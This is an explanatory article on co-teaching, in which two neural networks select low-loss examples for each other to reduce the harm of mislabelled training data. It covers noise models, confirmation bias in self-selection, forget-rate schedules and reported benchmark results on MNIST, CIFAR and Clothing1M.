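# Co-teaching: how two neural networks filter mislabelled training examples for each other, and why their different starting points matter

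## What goes wrong when a network chooses its own training examples?

Co-teaching is a method for training neural networks on data with some wrong labels. Two networks train side by side, and each picks the examples the other learns from. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Co-teaching* to fix a fault in a simpler method, in which a single network picks its own examples.

### Labels, loss and training

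Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A training example is a picture with a label, which names the class the picture supposedly belongs to. The network outputs a probability for every class, and a number called the loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the label. If the label is "dog", the loss is about 0.1 when the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 when it gives "dog" a probability of 0.01.

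The outputs depend on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers, often millions of them. Their starting values, usually random, are the network's initialisation. Training then changes the weights by gradient descent. The program takes a small batch of examples, computes which change in each weight would lower the loss on that batch, and moves every weight a small step in that direction. One full pass through the training data is an epoch. Han and colleagues trained their networks for 200 epochs, using batches of 128 examples.

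The loss is like the height of a landscape, and the weights are like a position in it. A convex loss is a single bowl, so training leads to the same floor from any starting point. Deep networks have non-convex losses, which are more like hill country with several valleys, and the starting point can decide which valley training reaches. Two copies of one network with different initialisations can therefore end training with different weights and different predictions.

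### Where the wrong labels come from

Accurate labels are expensive. In *Decoupling "when to update" from "how to update"*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2017) say that two common substitutes are crowdsourcing to non-experts and mining data collected for another purpose, such as the text next to an image on a web page. For their experiment, they needed photographs labelled by gender but had only ones labelled by name, so they used an online service that guesses gender from a name. Unisex names can cause errors in such guesses. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) collected pictures through Google image search and paid three to five workers to check each one. Almost a third of the 212,588 pictures did not belong to the class that had been searched for.

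Labels are rarely checked on that scale, and without such checks nobody knows which ones are wrong. Researchers therefore usually take a dataset with good labels and corrupt it themselves. They call the resulting labels noisy, meaning any of them may be wrong, and call an example clean if its label is right. The noise rate, written ε, is the fraction of examples with a wrong label. A transition matrix T describes the corruption. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of true class i has the label j.

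Han and colleagues used two such matrices. Symmetric noise spreads the errors evenly over the other classes, so with n classes each diagonal entry is 1 − ε and every other entry is ε/(n − 1). Pair noise sends all of a class's errors to one other class, as when annotators confuse two similar breeds or car models, so each row has 1 − ε on the diagonal, ε in one other place and zeros elsewhere. With ten classes, the labels of a single true class divide as follows.

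| Noise | Right label | The one rival class | Each of the other eight classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 50% | 50% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Pair, 45% | 55% | 45% | 0% |

The pair setting is much harder than the symmetric one, even though it has fewer wrong labels. The right label outnumbers any given wrong one by nine to one under symmetric noise, but only by eleven to nine under pair noise. Past 50% pair noise, the wrong label would be more common than the right one, and a network with no other information could not tell which was true.

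Papers do not always define the noise rate in the same way. In some experiments, a "corrupted" label is redrawn at random from all the classes, so it is sometimes still correct. With ten classes, corrupting 50% of the labels this way makes only 45% of them wrong. Both matrices also simplify by assuming that an error depends only on the true class, not on the individual picture. But Jiang and colleagues found that in real web data, mislabelled pictures often look like correctly labelled ones, and many belong to no class in the dataset.

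### What networks learn first

A large network can fit wrong labels as completely as right ones. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by replacing every label in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with a random one. Their networks still reached 100% or nearly 100% accuracy on the training set, but they scored only about 10% on new pictures, the same as guessing. The random labels had no pattern to learn, so the networks had memorised them one by one.

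Selection is possible because a network learns patterns that many examples share before it fits the wrong labels, which share no pattern and have to be learned one by one. This is called the memorisation effect. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a small network for a single epoch from each of 100 random initialisations. With real data, the network classified many examples correctly almost every time and others wrongly almost every time, so some examples are easy from nearly any starting point. With random data, these differences largely disappeared. The researchers then gave between 20% and 80% of the training examples random labels. Accuracy on separate, correctly labelled pictures peaked while accuracy on the training set was still low, then fell as the network fitted the wrong labels. *On the geometry of generalization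 and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) recounts a similar theoretical result for deep linear networks, a simplified kind that mathematicians can analyse, in which gradient descent learns the strongest regularities in the data first and the noisy ones late.

Jiang and colleagues later repeated the experiments at ten noise levels and saw the same peak and fall with artificial, symmetric noise. With wrong labels from the web, the fall was far smaller, and on a dataset of car models it almost vanished. They concluded that networks "may not learn patterns first" on such data. This evidence is indirect, because the fall would also be small if web errors simply did less damage, as they did in these experiments. Still, it fits the observation in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* (2020) that methods built on the memorisation effect often work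 better on random errors than on realistic ones.

*Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) reports a more direct exception. Liu and Lu trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113 with some of the answers falsified, and in the first epochs the networks fitted the false answers slightly faster than the true ones. The same happened on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, so the effect is not limited to arithmetic. They computed each update from the whole training set, and they argue that a mislabelled example can then affect the update more than a correctly labelled one. Co-teaching and related methods train on small batches, so the older finding that networks fit correct labels first still holds for them, but that order now seems to depend on the data and the training set-up.

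### Why a low loss suggests a right label

When a network learns general patterns before it memorises individual errors, comparing losses is a quick way to find examples that may be mislabelled. Partway through training, the network has learned what dogs generally look like, so a dog labelled "dog" has a low loss and a cat labelled "dog" has a high one. Small-loss selection means training only on the examples in each batch with the lowest loss, on the assumption that their labels are probably correct.

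In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, Gui, Wang and Tian (2021) worked out when it is sound to assume that clean examples have lower loss than mislabelled ones. They considered an ideal network with the lowest possible average loss over unlimited noisy data. For a picture of class i, this network outputs exactly row i of the transition matrix T. Among pictures labelled "dog", a real dog therefore has a loss of −log T(dog, dog) and a mislabelled cat has a loss of −log T(cat, dog). The clean example has the lower loss if every diagonal entry of T is the largest in its row and its column.

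For ten classes and 50% symmetric noise, the formula gives a loss of 0.69 for clean examples and 2.89 for mislabelled ones. For 45% pair noise, the losses are much closer, at 0.60 and 0.80. These figures assume an ideal network. Gui and colleagues also derived how far a real network's probabilities can be off while clean examples are still guaranteed to have lower losses than mislabelled ones. The limit is half the gap between the two matrix entries, or 0.22 in the symmetric case and 0.05 in the pair case. In their experiments with 50% and 60% pair noise, where the condition fails, some mislabelled examples had lower losses than clean ones.

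A better network therefore makes a better selection. Gui and colleagues checked this by training on a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of a noisy dataset. Training on more data widened the gap between the losses of clean and mislabelled examples, and a larger share of the selected examples were correctly labelled.

Even a good network discards some correctly labelled pictures, because a picture that is difficult to classify can also have a high loss. A looser cut-off keeps more of these pictures but also lets in more wrong labels, a trade-off that *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) treats as inherent in the criterion. The problem is worst for rare classes. According to *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021), networks give their correctly labelled examples large losses early in training, so the selection passes them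 over. *Toward Reliable Infant Pose Estimation* (2026) notes that the criterion applies less directly to regression, where the network predicts a quantity such as the position of a joint.

### One network as its own judge

The simplest way to use the test is self-selection, in which one network ranks the examples and then trains on the ones it chose. The idea was around before it was used against wrong labels. In self-paced learning, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2010, the program alternates between two steps. It first selects every example whose loss is at most a threshold λ, keeping the model's weights fixed. It then trains the model on those examples. The threshold rises over time, so harder examples enter later.

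Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) brought this into deep learning with noisy labels in *MentorNet*. The full system has an extra network, the mentor, which learns how to weight examples for a student, but this requires some examples whose labels are known to be right. Without them, the mentor can only apply a fixed rule such as the threshold above, so the student's own losses determine which examples the student trains on. This version, self-paced MentorNet, is the one-network baseline in the co-teaching papers. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2020) call it "self-teaching" in *SemiNLL*.

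*What Objective Does Self-paced Learning Indeed Optimize?* (Meng, Zhao and Jiang, 2015) showed that such a procedure amounts to minimising a capped loss, which equals the ordinary loss up to a threshold λ and is constant above it. Where the loss is constant, its gradient is zero, so an example whose loss is above λ has no influence on the weights. This makes the method resistant to wrong labels, but it also prevents the network from learning from correctly labelled examples whose loss is above λ.

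Suppose a network trains only on examples with a loss below a threshold of 1, and a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog" (the numbers here are invented). By chance, the network's initialisation and first few batches lead it to give "dog" a probability of 0.4 for this picture. The loss is 0.92, so the network trains on the picture, which raises the probability of "dog" to, say, 0.6 and lowers the loss to 0.51. The picture now looks cleaner, so the network selects it again in the next epoch, and the probability rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. The label is still wrong, and the loss has fallen only because the network has trained on it. Meanwhile, a correctly labelled dog of an unusual breed, with a probability of 0.3 and a loss of 1.20, is excluded. Its gradient is therefore zero, although training on it could have corrected what the network has learned about dogs.

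This loop is confirmation bias. Wang and colleagues describe it the same way, noting that a wrongly selected example may keep passing as clean because the model has overfitted to its label. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines confirmation bias as favouring the examples selected at the start of training, when the network has learned least.

The network can undo some of its selection mistakes because it also trains on cats labelled "cat", which lowers the probability of "dog" for anything that looks like a cat. The strength of this correction depends on the noise. With 50% symmetric noise, nine cats are labelled "cat" for each one labelled "dog", so an early mistake has a good chance of being undone. With 45% pair noise, the ratio is only eleven to nine, and accidentally selecting a few dozen cats labelled "dog" can shift the network's boundary between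 the two classes. Other cats labelled "dog" then get lower losses and pass the threshold too.

More training makes matters worse. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz point out that once a network has learned the general pattern, it already predicts most clean examples correctly and changes little in response to them. Mislabelled examples therefore cause a growing share of the changes, so any that the network has selected influence it more late in training. *Understanding and Mitigating the Bias in Sample Selection* (2024) reports that a network selecting for itself also aggravates class imbalance as training goes on. And because selecting clean examples depends on how good the network is, a network that has learned from wrong labels then selects worse.

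A single network can reduce the problem. In MentorNet, Jiang and colleagues drop examples at random for the first fifth of training, so the network's predictions can settle before they affect which examples are kept. Wang and colleagues select examples anew for every batch instead of once per epoch, so a mistaken selection doesn't last a whole epoch. In both cases, the network still selects examples using the same weights it is training, so an error it has learned distorts its next selection. Small-loss selection is nevertheless still widely used, and *Holistic Reliability Propagation* (2026) still lists confirmation bias as something a single network "easily falls into".

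The hypothetical cat image labelled "dog" passed the threshold because of one network's starting weights and early batches. With different ones, the network might have given "dog" a probability of 0.05, and the resulting loss of 3.0 would have excluded the image. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) compares trained networks and concludes that they have "one way to learn and N ways to memorize". If so, two networks should recognize dogs in largely the same way but memorize different wrong labels.

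## How do two networks filter examples for each other?

If two networks memorise different wrong labels, each can screen out some of the examples that would mislead the other. In co-teaching, each network selects its small-loss examples from every batch and passes them to the other network, called its peer, to train on. This exchange is called the cross-update.

### The algorithm, step by step

Han and colleagues start with two networks, f and g, which have the same architecture but different random initialisations. The user sets a learning rate η, which controls the size of each weight update, and two numbers, τ and T_k, which control how many examples the networks drop. Training then repeats the steps below.

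1. At the start of epoch T, the program shuffles the training set and divides it into batches.
2. Both networks process the whole batch, so every example gets one loss from f and another from g.
3. The program keeps the fraction R(T) of the batch on which f has the lowest losses. This is f's selection, D_f. It finds g's selection, D_g, in the same way.
4. Network f takes a gradient step on g's selection: w_f ← w_f − η∇ℓ(f, D_g).
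5. Network g takes a gradient step on f's selection: w_g ← w_g − η∇ℓ(g, D_f).
6. After the last batch of the epoch, the program updates the keep rate R(T).

The networks exchange only lists of examples. They don't change the labels, and each network computes its own loss and gradient on the examples the other selected. Rejected examples stay in the dataset, so a network can still select them in a later epoch. If each network trained on its own selection, the program would just run self-selection twice. The same would be true if the two networks had identical weights, because they would select the same examples.

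The code that Han and colleagues released makes both selections before updating either network. It also divides the loss by the number of selected examples twice. The second division has little effect with Adam, the training method they used, because Adam rescales each step by the size of recent gradients. With plain gradient descent and 64 selected examples, it would make every step 64 times too small. The free software library Cleanlab has an adapted version with the same double division. This version also skips the last batch of an epoch if it has fewer than 16 examples, because a step based on one mislabelled example could do real damage.

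### Why the keep rate starts at 1 and falls

The keep rate follows a fixed schedule:

R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T/T_k, 1)

Here τ is the final forget rate, the fraction of each batch that the networks end up dropping, and T_k is the number of epochs they take to reach it. Han and colleagues set T_k to 10 and τ to the noise rate. With 50% noise and batches of 128, each network keeps all 128 examples at first, 96 after five epochs, and 64 from the tenth epoch on.

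There are two reasons to keep every example at the start of training. An untrained network gives each of ten classes a probability of about 0.1, so every example has a loss of about 2.3 and ranking examples by loss is close to random. Dropping some at that point would discard data without any benefit. Han and colleagues give the second reason, which is that wrong labels do little harm early on because of the memorisation effect. The networks therefore only need to be dropping high-loss examples by the time memorisation begins, and T_k is in effect a guess at when that is.

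The guess doesn't have to be precise. Han and colleagues tried T_k values of 5, 10 and 15, each with three shapes of curve, on MNIST with 45% pair noise. Eight of the nine combinations reached test accuracies between 87.3% and 88.4%. They describe the results as stable, but the ninth combination reached only 75.6%. The reason is unclear because the paper's formula shapes the curve by raising T to a power, whereas the released code raises τ to that power. If they ran the released code, the forget rate in the ninth case climbed to 0.67 within five epochs before dropping back to 0.45, so the networks were discarding most of each batch before they could rank the examples well.

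The schedule is also the same for every dataset, which is unlikely to be ideal. *Searching to Exploit Memorization Effect in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that searches for a better one. It trained co-teaching repeatedly with different schedules and scored each on separate, correctly labelled examples. Every candidate schedule started at 1 and fell, but could rise again later so that the networks could go on learning if they had dropped too many examples. With 50% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, the best schedule of the original form gave 47.1% accuracy and the best from the wider family gave 50.8%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the corresponding figures with 45% pair noise were 27.3% and 32.4%. The search takes a lot of computation because every candidate requires a training run.

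### A batch of six examples

In a hypothetical batch of six examples with a keep rate of two thirds, networks A and B each select four to pass to the other.

| Example | Label | Loss in A | Loss in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | right | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| b | right | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| c | right | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| d | right | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| e | wrong | 0.25 | 1.9 |
| f | wrong | 2.0 | 0.28 |

Network A selects a, b, d and e. Network B selects a, c, d and f. Each accepts one mislabelled example and rejects one clean one. They then swap selections, so A trains on a, c, d and f, and B trains on a, b, d and e.

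Each network still trains on one wrong label, as it would have without the swap, but now the label is one it had rejected. Network A's loss was higher on f than on any other example in the batch, but A trains on f because B selected it.

A high loss also means a large gradient. Before a network computes probabilities, it computes a score for each class, and a training step pushes up the score of the labelled class. With cross-entropy, the strength of this push is 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the label. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a probability of 0.14, so f pushes A with a strength of 0.86. If A had trained on its own selection, e would have pushed it with a strength of only 0.22. The table gives the sum of these pushes for all the examples A trains on. This sum is a rough measure, since the effect on the weights also depends on the rest of the network.

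| Rule | A trains on | B trains on | Share of A's total push from a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | a, b, d, e | a, c, d, f | 29% |
| Co-teaching | a, c, d, f | a, b, d, e | 48% |
| Intersection | a, d | a, d | 0% |

Co-teaching looks worse than self-selection on this one batch. But the swap also gives A the clean example c, which A had rejected, in place of the clean example b. Example c pushes A with a strength of 0.59, against 0.18 for b. The swap therefore increases the influence of both difficult clean examples and wrong labels.

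Keeping only the examples that both networks selected removes both wrong labels. It also removes b and c, half of the clean examples, and leaves the two from which the networks have least to learn, so A's total push falls from 1.81 under co-teaching to 0.35. A wrong label would still get through if both networks had a low loss on it. Some later methods nevertheless filter this way.

Neither rule uses all the information in the two sets of losses. Ranking the six examples by the average of their two losses would have selected exactly a, b, c and d.

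### Does peer review remove the error?

Han and colleagues compare co-teaching to peer review. They write that students find it hard to spot mistakes in their own exam papers, but that classmates can spot them more easily.

The batch of six illustrates part of this. If each network selected its own training examples, A would train on e and reinforce its own mistake. In co-teaching, B trains on e instead. B has a loss of 1.9 on e, and it also trains on clean examples that push it the other way. A doesn't train on e as long as B's loss on it stays too high for B to select it.

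However, the mistake can still return to A indirectly. If A keeps selecting e, B keeps training on it, and B's loss on e may eventually fall far enough for B to select it too. A then trains on e, so both networks are training on the wrong label and swapping selections no longer protects them. Han and colleagues claim only that an error is not "directly transferred back". They expect the peer to weaken it, because a network that has learned the general pattern is less affected by a few contrary labels. That is plausible early in training, but they offer it as an intuition and leave a proof to future work.

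The comparison with classmates no longer holds once a mistake is found. A classmate marks the error as wrong, whereas A's rejection of f keeps f out of B's training but not out of A's own. Each network still trains on examples chosen by a single network, now its peer instead of itself. If the two networks rank examples equally well, the peer's selection will on average contain as many wrong labels as the network's own, so the swap by itself does not improve label precision, the share of selected examples whose labels are correct. In the batch of six, label precision is 75% for each network before and after the swap. Any advantage has to build up over many batches, as the networks avoid reinforcing their own mistakes and so become better at ranking. It also requires the two networks to make different mistakes.

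### How many examples to drop

Han and colleagues tested several values of τ on MNIST and found that the noise rate ε was not the best choice, even though a perfect ranking would then drop every wrong label and nothing else. The table gives test accuracy for each value of τ, which is written as a multiple of ε.

| Noise | 0.5ε | 0.75ε | ε | 1.25ε | 1.5ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair, 45% | 66.74% | 77.86% | 87.63% | 97.89% | 69.47% |
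| Symmetric, 50% | 75.89% | 82.00% | 91.32% | 98.62% | 79.43% |
| Symmetric, 20% | 94.94% | 96.25% | 97.25% | 98.90% | 99.39% |

If the networks drop too few examples, they train on wrong labels however well they rank the examples. With 45% pair noise and τ at half the noise rate, they keep 77.5% of each batch, but only 55% of the batch is clean, so even a perfect ranking would leave 29% of the selected labels wrong. When τ equals the noise rate, a perfect ranking would leave none, but a real network selects a mislabelled example for every clean one it wrongly rejects. At 1.25 times the noise rate, the networks keep 44% of the batch, so they can reject a fifth of the clean examples without having to accept any wrong labels. Raising τ from the noise rate to this level increases accuracy by ten percentage points.

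Yao and colleagues found the same pattern. Their program chose schedules that dropped a larger share of examples than the noise rate. Their explanation, which matches the batch of six, is that examples with large losses usually have large gradients, so keeping a mislabelled one does more harm than dropping a clean one.

When the share of examples discarded is 1.5 times the noise rate, accuracy falls sharply in the two noisier settings, to 69% and 79%. Han and colleagues suggest that the networks no longer get enough data. But with 50% symmetric noise they still keep a quarter of each batch, or 15,000 digits across MNIST, which is normally plenty for such an easy task. Networks would score close to 69% and 79% if they could not recognise three and two of the ten digits, respectively. This could happen if they rejected nearly all examples of the digits with the highest losses and so never learned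 them. That explanation is a guess, because Han and colleagues do not report accuracy for each digit.

The forget rate can exceed the noise rate only by a narrow margin. With 45% pair noise, a forget rate of 56% worked very well, but 68% failed badly. These results come only from MNIST. On harder datasets, more clean examples have high losses, so dropping extra examples probably does more harm.

### When the noise rate is unknown

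All the experiments above rely on knowing the noise rate, which is rarely available outside them. Han and colleagues knew it because they had added the noise themselves. For other cases, they suggest estimating it from a validation set, a group of examples set aside for checking.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, estimate it from the noisy data alone. They split the data into two halves, train a network on one half, and count how often its predictions match the given labels in the other half. They argue that a large network trained in the ordinary way reproduces the noise it was trained on, so it predicts class j for a picture of true class i with probability T_ij, the entry in the transition matrix. The given label is also j with probability T_ij. If the two are independent, they match with a probability equal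 to the sum of the squares of row i. For c classes, this gives

- symmetric noise: (1 − ε)² + ε²/(c − 1)
- pair noise: (1 − ε)² + ε²

With ten classes and symmetric noise, predictions and labels should match 27.8% of the time if the noise rate is 50%. Someone who observes that match rate can therefore infer the noise rate.

The noise estimate depends on the type of noise, which is usually unknown too. A match rate of 50.5% means 45% noise if the noise is pair noise, but only 30% if it is symmetric. Close to 50% pair noise, a small measurement error also produces a large error in the estimate, because the match rate barely changes. It is 52% at a noise rate of 40% and 50.5% at 45%. Ordinary mistakes by the network also lower the match rate and make the data look noisier than they are, though the MNIST results suggest that a slight overestimate may do no harm.

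Chen and colleagues also use the match between label and prediction as a filter. They first train the two networks on the examples that match, and add most of the others later. By their formulas, this filter would reduce 50% symmetric noise to 10%. It would help much less with 45% pair noise, where co-teaching has the most difficulty, reducing it only to 40%.

A more recent approach sets the forget rate during training. Schäfer, Kälber and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header*, found that the fixed schedule worked poorly when they did not know the noise rate. They replaced it with a rule based on the share of examples in each batch for which the two networks predict different classes:

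forget rate = min(0.1 + 0.2 × share of disagreements, 0.5)

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz had earlier used disagreement to choose which examples to train on, but here it only determines how many to drop. If A and B disagreed about only e and f in the batch of six, the forget rate would be 0.17. Each network would then drop one example, although two have wrong labels.

The share of disagreements can't exceed 1, so with these constants the forget rate is always between 0.1 and 0.3, below the limit of 0.5. This makes the rule unsuitable for very noisy data. If half the labels were wrong, the networks would still keep at least 70% of each batch, and at least 29% of the labels they kept would be wrong. The rule also tends to reverse the original schedule. If the networks disagree most at first and become more alike as they train, they drop the most examples early and the fewest late, when memorisation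 is the greater danger.

Schäfer and colleagues tested the rule on two sets of medical images and two of industrial defects, with up to 15% of labels wrongly swapped between similar-looking images. At 15% noise, co-teaching with the new rule reached an average accuracy of 92.3%, against 90.5% for ordinary training. With no added noise, it reached 97.3% against 98.5%, perhaps because the rule always discards at least a tenth of the batch. The advantage at 15% noise is small, given that results varied by two to three percentage points across datasets and runs. The comparison with ordinary training also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the adaptive rate and how much from co-teaching itself.

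A single noise rate for the whole dataset, even a correct one, can filter badly if some classes are noisier than others. Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, where they trained networks to recognise new objects, such as supernovae, in telescope images. Their "real" class consisted of artificial objects they had inserted into the images, so its labels were reliable. Their "bogus" class consisted of everything the telescope software had detected, including some real objects. In their noisiest test, 35% of the "bogus" labels were wrong, or about 18% of all labels. Dropping the 18% of examples with the highest losses could discard faint but correctly labelled real objects and keep many wrong "bogus" labels. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues therefore rank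 each class separately and give each its own forget rate. This directs the filtering at the noisy class, but the user has to supply two noise rates instead of one.

### The descent from co-training

The idea of two models teaching each other is two decades older than co-teaching. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, wanted to classify web pages when they had many pages but few labels. They noticed that a page can be described by the words on it or by the words in the links that point to it. They called these descriptions views, and assumed that either view would be enough to classify the page given enough labelled data.

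The task in the experiment was to pick out course home pages among 1,051 pages from four university computer science departments. Two simple classifiers started with the same 12 labelled pages, one learning from the page text and the other from the link text. In each round, each classifier labelled the four unlabelled pages it was most confident about, one as a course page and three as other pages. Those pages joined the training set, and both classifiers trained again. After 30 rounds, the two classifiers combined had an error rate of 5.0%, compared with 11.1% when they trained on the 12 labelled pages alone. The page classifier improved much more than the link classifier, whose error rate only fell from 12.4% to 11.6%.

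Blum and Mitchell also proved that this can work even when the guesses are poor. Their proof assumes that the two views are independent once the class is known. Among course pages, for example, knowing the words on a page would not help predict the words in its links. Suppose that 22% of pages are course pages, that the word "handouts" appears on 10% of pages, and that half of those are course pages (the last two numbers are invented). Labelling only the pages with "handouts" as course pages misses 77% of the course pages and wrongly includes 6% of the others. But within each class, these errors are random with respect to the link words. An algorithm that tolerates random errors can therefore learn from the link words and these labels, provided the two error rates add up to less than 1. Here they add up to 0.84, and the proof shows that the sum is below 1 whenever the first guess is better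 than chance.

Co-teaching borrows the two learners and the exchange between them from co-training. Co-training's classifiers label data that is mostly unlabelled, while co-teaching's networks start with a label for every example and only decide which examples to use. Co-teaching also relies on the memorisation effect, which co-training does not use. Its exchange is stricter, because each network trains only on its peer's selection, and both networks select again in every batch. In the 1998 co-training experiment, all the newly labelled pages went into one shared training set, so each classifier also trained on its own guesses, and wrong guesses stayed in the set permanently.

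The most important difference from co-training is that co-teaching has only one view of the data. Both networks see the same pictures with the same labels, and they differ only in their initialisations and in dropout, which switches off random parts of each network during training. The proof for co-training requires each learner's mistakes to look random to the other, but nothing guarantees this in co-teaching. Both networks may misclassify a cat that looks like a dog, for example. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the theory of co-training is very hard to transfer to their method, and they offer no guarantee in its place.

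## How much better is a pair than one network?

Han and colleagues offered experiments rather than a guarantee. They compared co-teaching with ordinary training on all the labels, with self-selection by one network, and with four other methods. Co-teaching differs from ordinary training both by dropping high-loss examples and by adding a second network, so the comparison with self-selection comes closer to measuring what the second network adds.

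### The original results

Every method used the same nine-layer convolutional network, a type that scans a picture with small filters. Han and colleagues trained it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with artificial label noise, and repeated each experiment five times. Their score is test accuracy, the share of new, correctly labelled pictures that the network classifies correctly, averaged over the last ten of the 200 epochs. Averaging over the final epochs penalises methods that do well at first and then memorise wrong labels.

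| Dataset and noise | Ordinary training | Self-selection | Co-teaching | Gain over self-selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pair 45% | 56.52% | 80.88% | 87.63% | 6.8 points |
| MNIST, symmetric 50% | 66.05% | 90.05% | 91.32% | 1.3 |
| MNIST, symmetric 20% | 94.05% | 96.70% | 97.25% | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10, pair 45% | 49.50% | 58.14% | 72.62% | 14.5 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 48.87% | 71.10% | 74.02% | 2.9 |
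| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 76.25% | 80.76% | 82.32% | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-100, pair 45% | 31.99% | 31.60% | 34.81% | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 25.21% | 39.00% | 41.37% | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 20% | 47.55% | 52.13% | 54.23% | 2.1 |

Co-teaching beat self-selection in all nine settings, but in seven of them the gain was about three points or less. Under symmetric noise, most of the improvement came from dropping high-loss examples. With 50% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, self-selection gained 22 points over ordinary training and the second network added 3. With 45% pair noise on the same dataset, self-selection gained 9 points and the second network added 14. Confirmation bias should do the most damage in this pair-noise setting, because correct labels only narrowly outnumber wrong ones.

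With the same noise on CIFAR-100, the gain was much smaller, and self-selection did no better than ordinary training. Han and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps neither network became good enough to rank examples well, because CIFAR-100 has only 500 training pictures per class. Swapping selections would then help little. The 6.8-point gain on MNIST is less certain than the others because the self-selection result varied by ±4.45 points.

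F-correction, which estimates the transition matrix and adjusts the network's predictions to allow for it, did better than Co-teaching on all three datasets with 20% symmetric noise. On CIFAR-100 it scored 61.9%, compared with 54.2% for Co-teaching. But with 45% pair noise it scored only 6.6% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%.

### Equally clean selections, different accuracy

Han and colleagues also tracked label precision. On MNIST with symmetric noise, self-selection and co-teaching chose equally clean examples, yet co-teaching was still slightly more accurate. They attribute this to the two networks' "different learning abilities", but don't explain how these would help if the selections were no cleaner.

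One possible answer is that label precision doesn't show which examples a network selects. In the batch of six, the swap left precision unchanged but gave network A a clean example it could learn more from. Repetition could matter too. A network that trains on the same 50 wrong labels in every epoch will probably memorise them more thoroughly than one that meets a different 50 each time, even though label precision is the same. Han and colleagues don't report which examples the networks selected, so we can't settle the question from their results. The accuracy differences to explain are also small, at 1.3 and 0.6 points.

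### What later runs confirmed

Two other groups reran co-teaching with smaller networks to compare it with their own new methods. Wei, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Combating noisy labels by agreement*, used a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10 and compared co-teaching with JoCoR. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement or Disagreement in Noise-tolerant Mutual Learning?*, used a six-layer network and compared it with MLC. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at the end of training.

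| Noise | Run by | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric 20% | Han and colleagues | 76.25% | 82.32% | 6.1 points |
| Symmetric 20% | Wei and colleagues | 69.18% | 78.23% | 9.1 |
| Symmetric 20% | Liu and colleagues | 64.97% | 74.08% | 9.1 |
| Symmetric 50% | Han and colleagues | 48.87% | 74.02% | 25.2 |
| Symmetric 50% | Wei and colleagues | 42.71% | 71.30% | 28.6 |
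| Pair 45% | Han and colleagues | 49.50% | 72.62% | 23.1 |
| Pair 45% | Liu and colleagues | 44.09% | 52.78% | 8.7 |

The gains under symmetric noise held up well, but the gain under pair noise shrank by almost two thirds. Co-teaching's 52.8% was lower than the 58.1% Han and colleagues reported for self-selection. A smaller network may rank examples too poorly when the noise is this hard. On MNIST, by contrast, Liu and colleagues reached 88.4% with 45% pair noise, close to the original 87.6%.

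Neither group tested self-selection under pair noise, so the strongest evidence that the second network matters, the 14.5-point gain, comes only from the original five runs.

Wei and colleagues also tested co-teaching on Clothing1M, a million pictures from shopping websites, an estimated 38.5% of them mislabelled. At the end of training, co-teaching scored 68.51% and ordinary training 64.68%. Liu and colleagues copied both figures from Wei and colleagues, so their paper doesn't independently confirm the result.

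The gap on Clothing1M also depends on when training stops. When Wei and colleagues chose the best epoch using correctly labelled validation pictures, co-teaching scored 69.21% and ordinary training 67.22%, so the gain fell from 3.8 points to 2.0. The effect was larger in the CIFAR-10 runs by Liu and colleagues. With 40% symmetric noise, co-teaching led by 24 points at the end of training but by only 4.5 when each method was at its best. With 80% noise, ordinary training peaked higher, at 35.5% against 31.0%. Much of co-teaching's advantage therefore comes from losing less accuracy late in training.

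Liu and colleagues picked the best epoch by test accuracy, which isn't possible in practice. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) tried a realistic alternative, keeping the epoch with the highest accuracy on a validation set whose labels were also noisy. The table gives their results on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine classes. Lookalike noise gives an image a wrong label that a trained classifier scores as plausible for that image.

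| Noise | Ordinary, last epochs | Ordinary, chosen epoch | Co-teaching, last epochs | Co-teaching, chosen epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric 20% | 84.0% | 91.3% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| Symmetric 50% | 52.3% | 93.0% | 82.8% | 87.7% |
| Lookalike 20% | 86.0% | 93.4% | 90.5% | 90.3% |
| Lookalike 50% | 56.5% | 76.3% | 86.5% | 89.6% |

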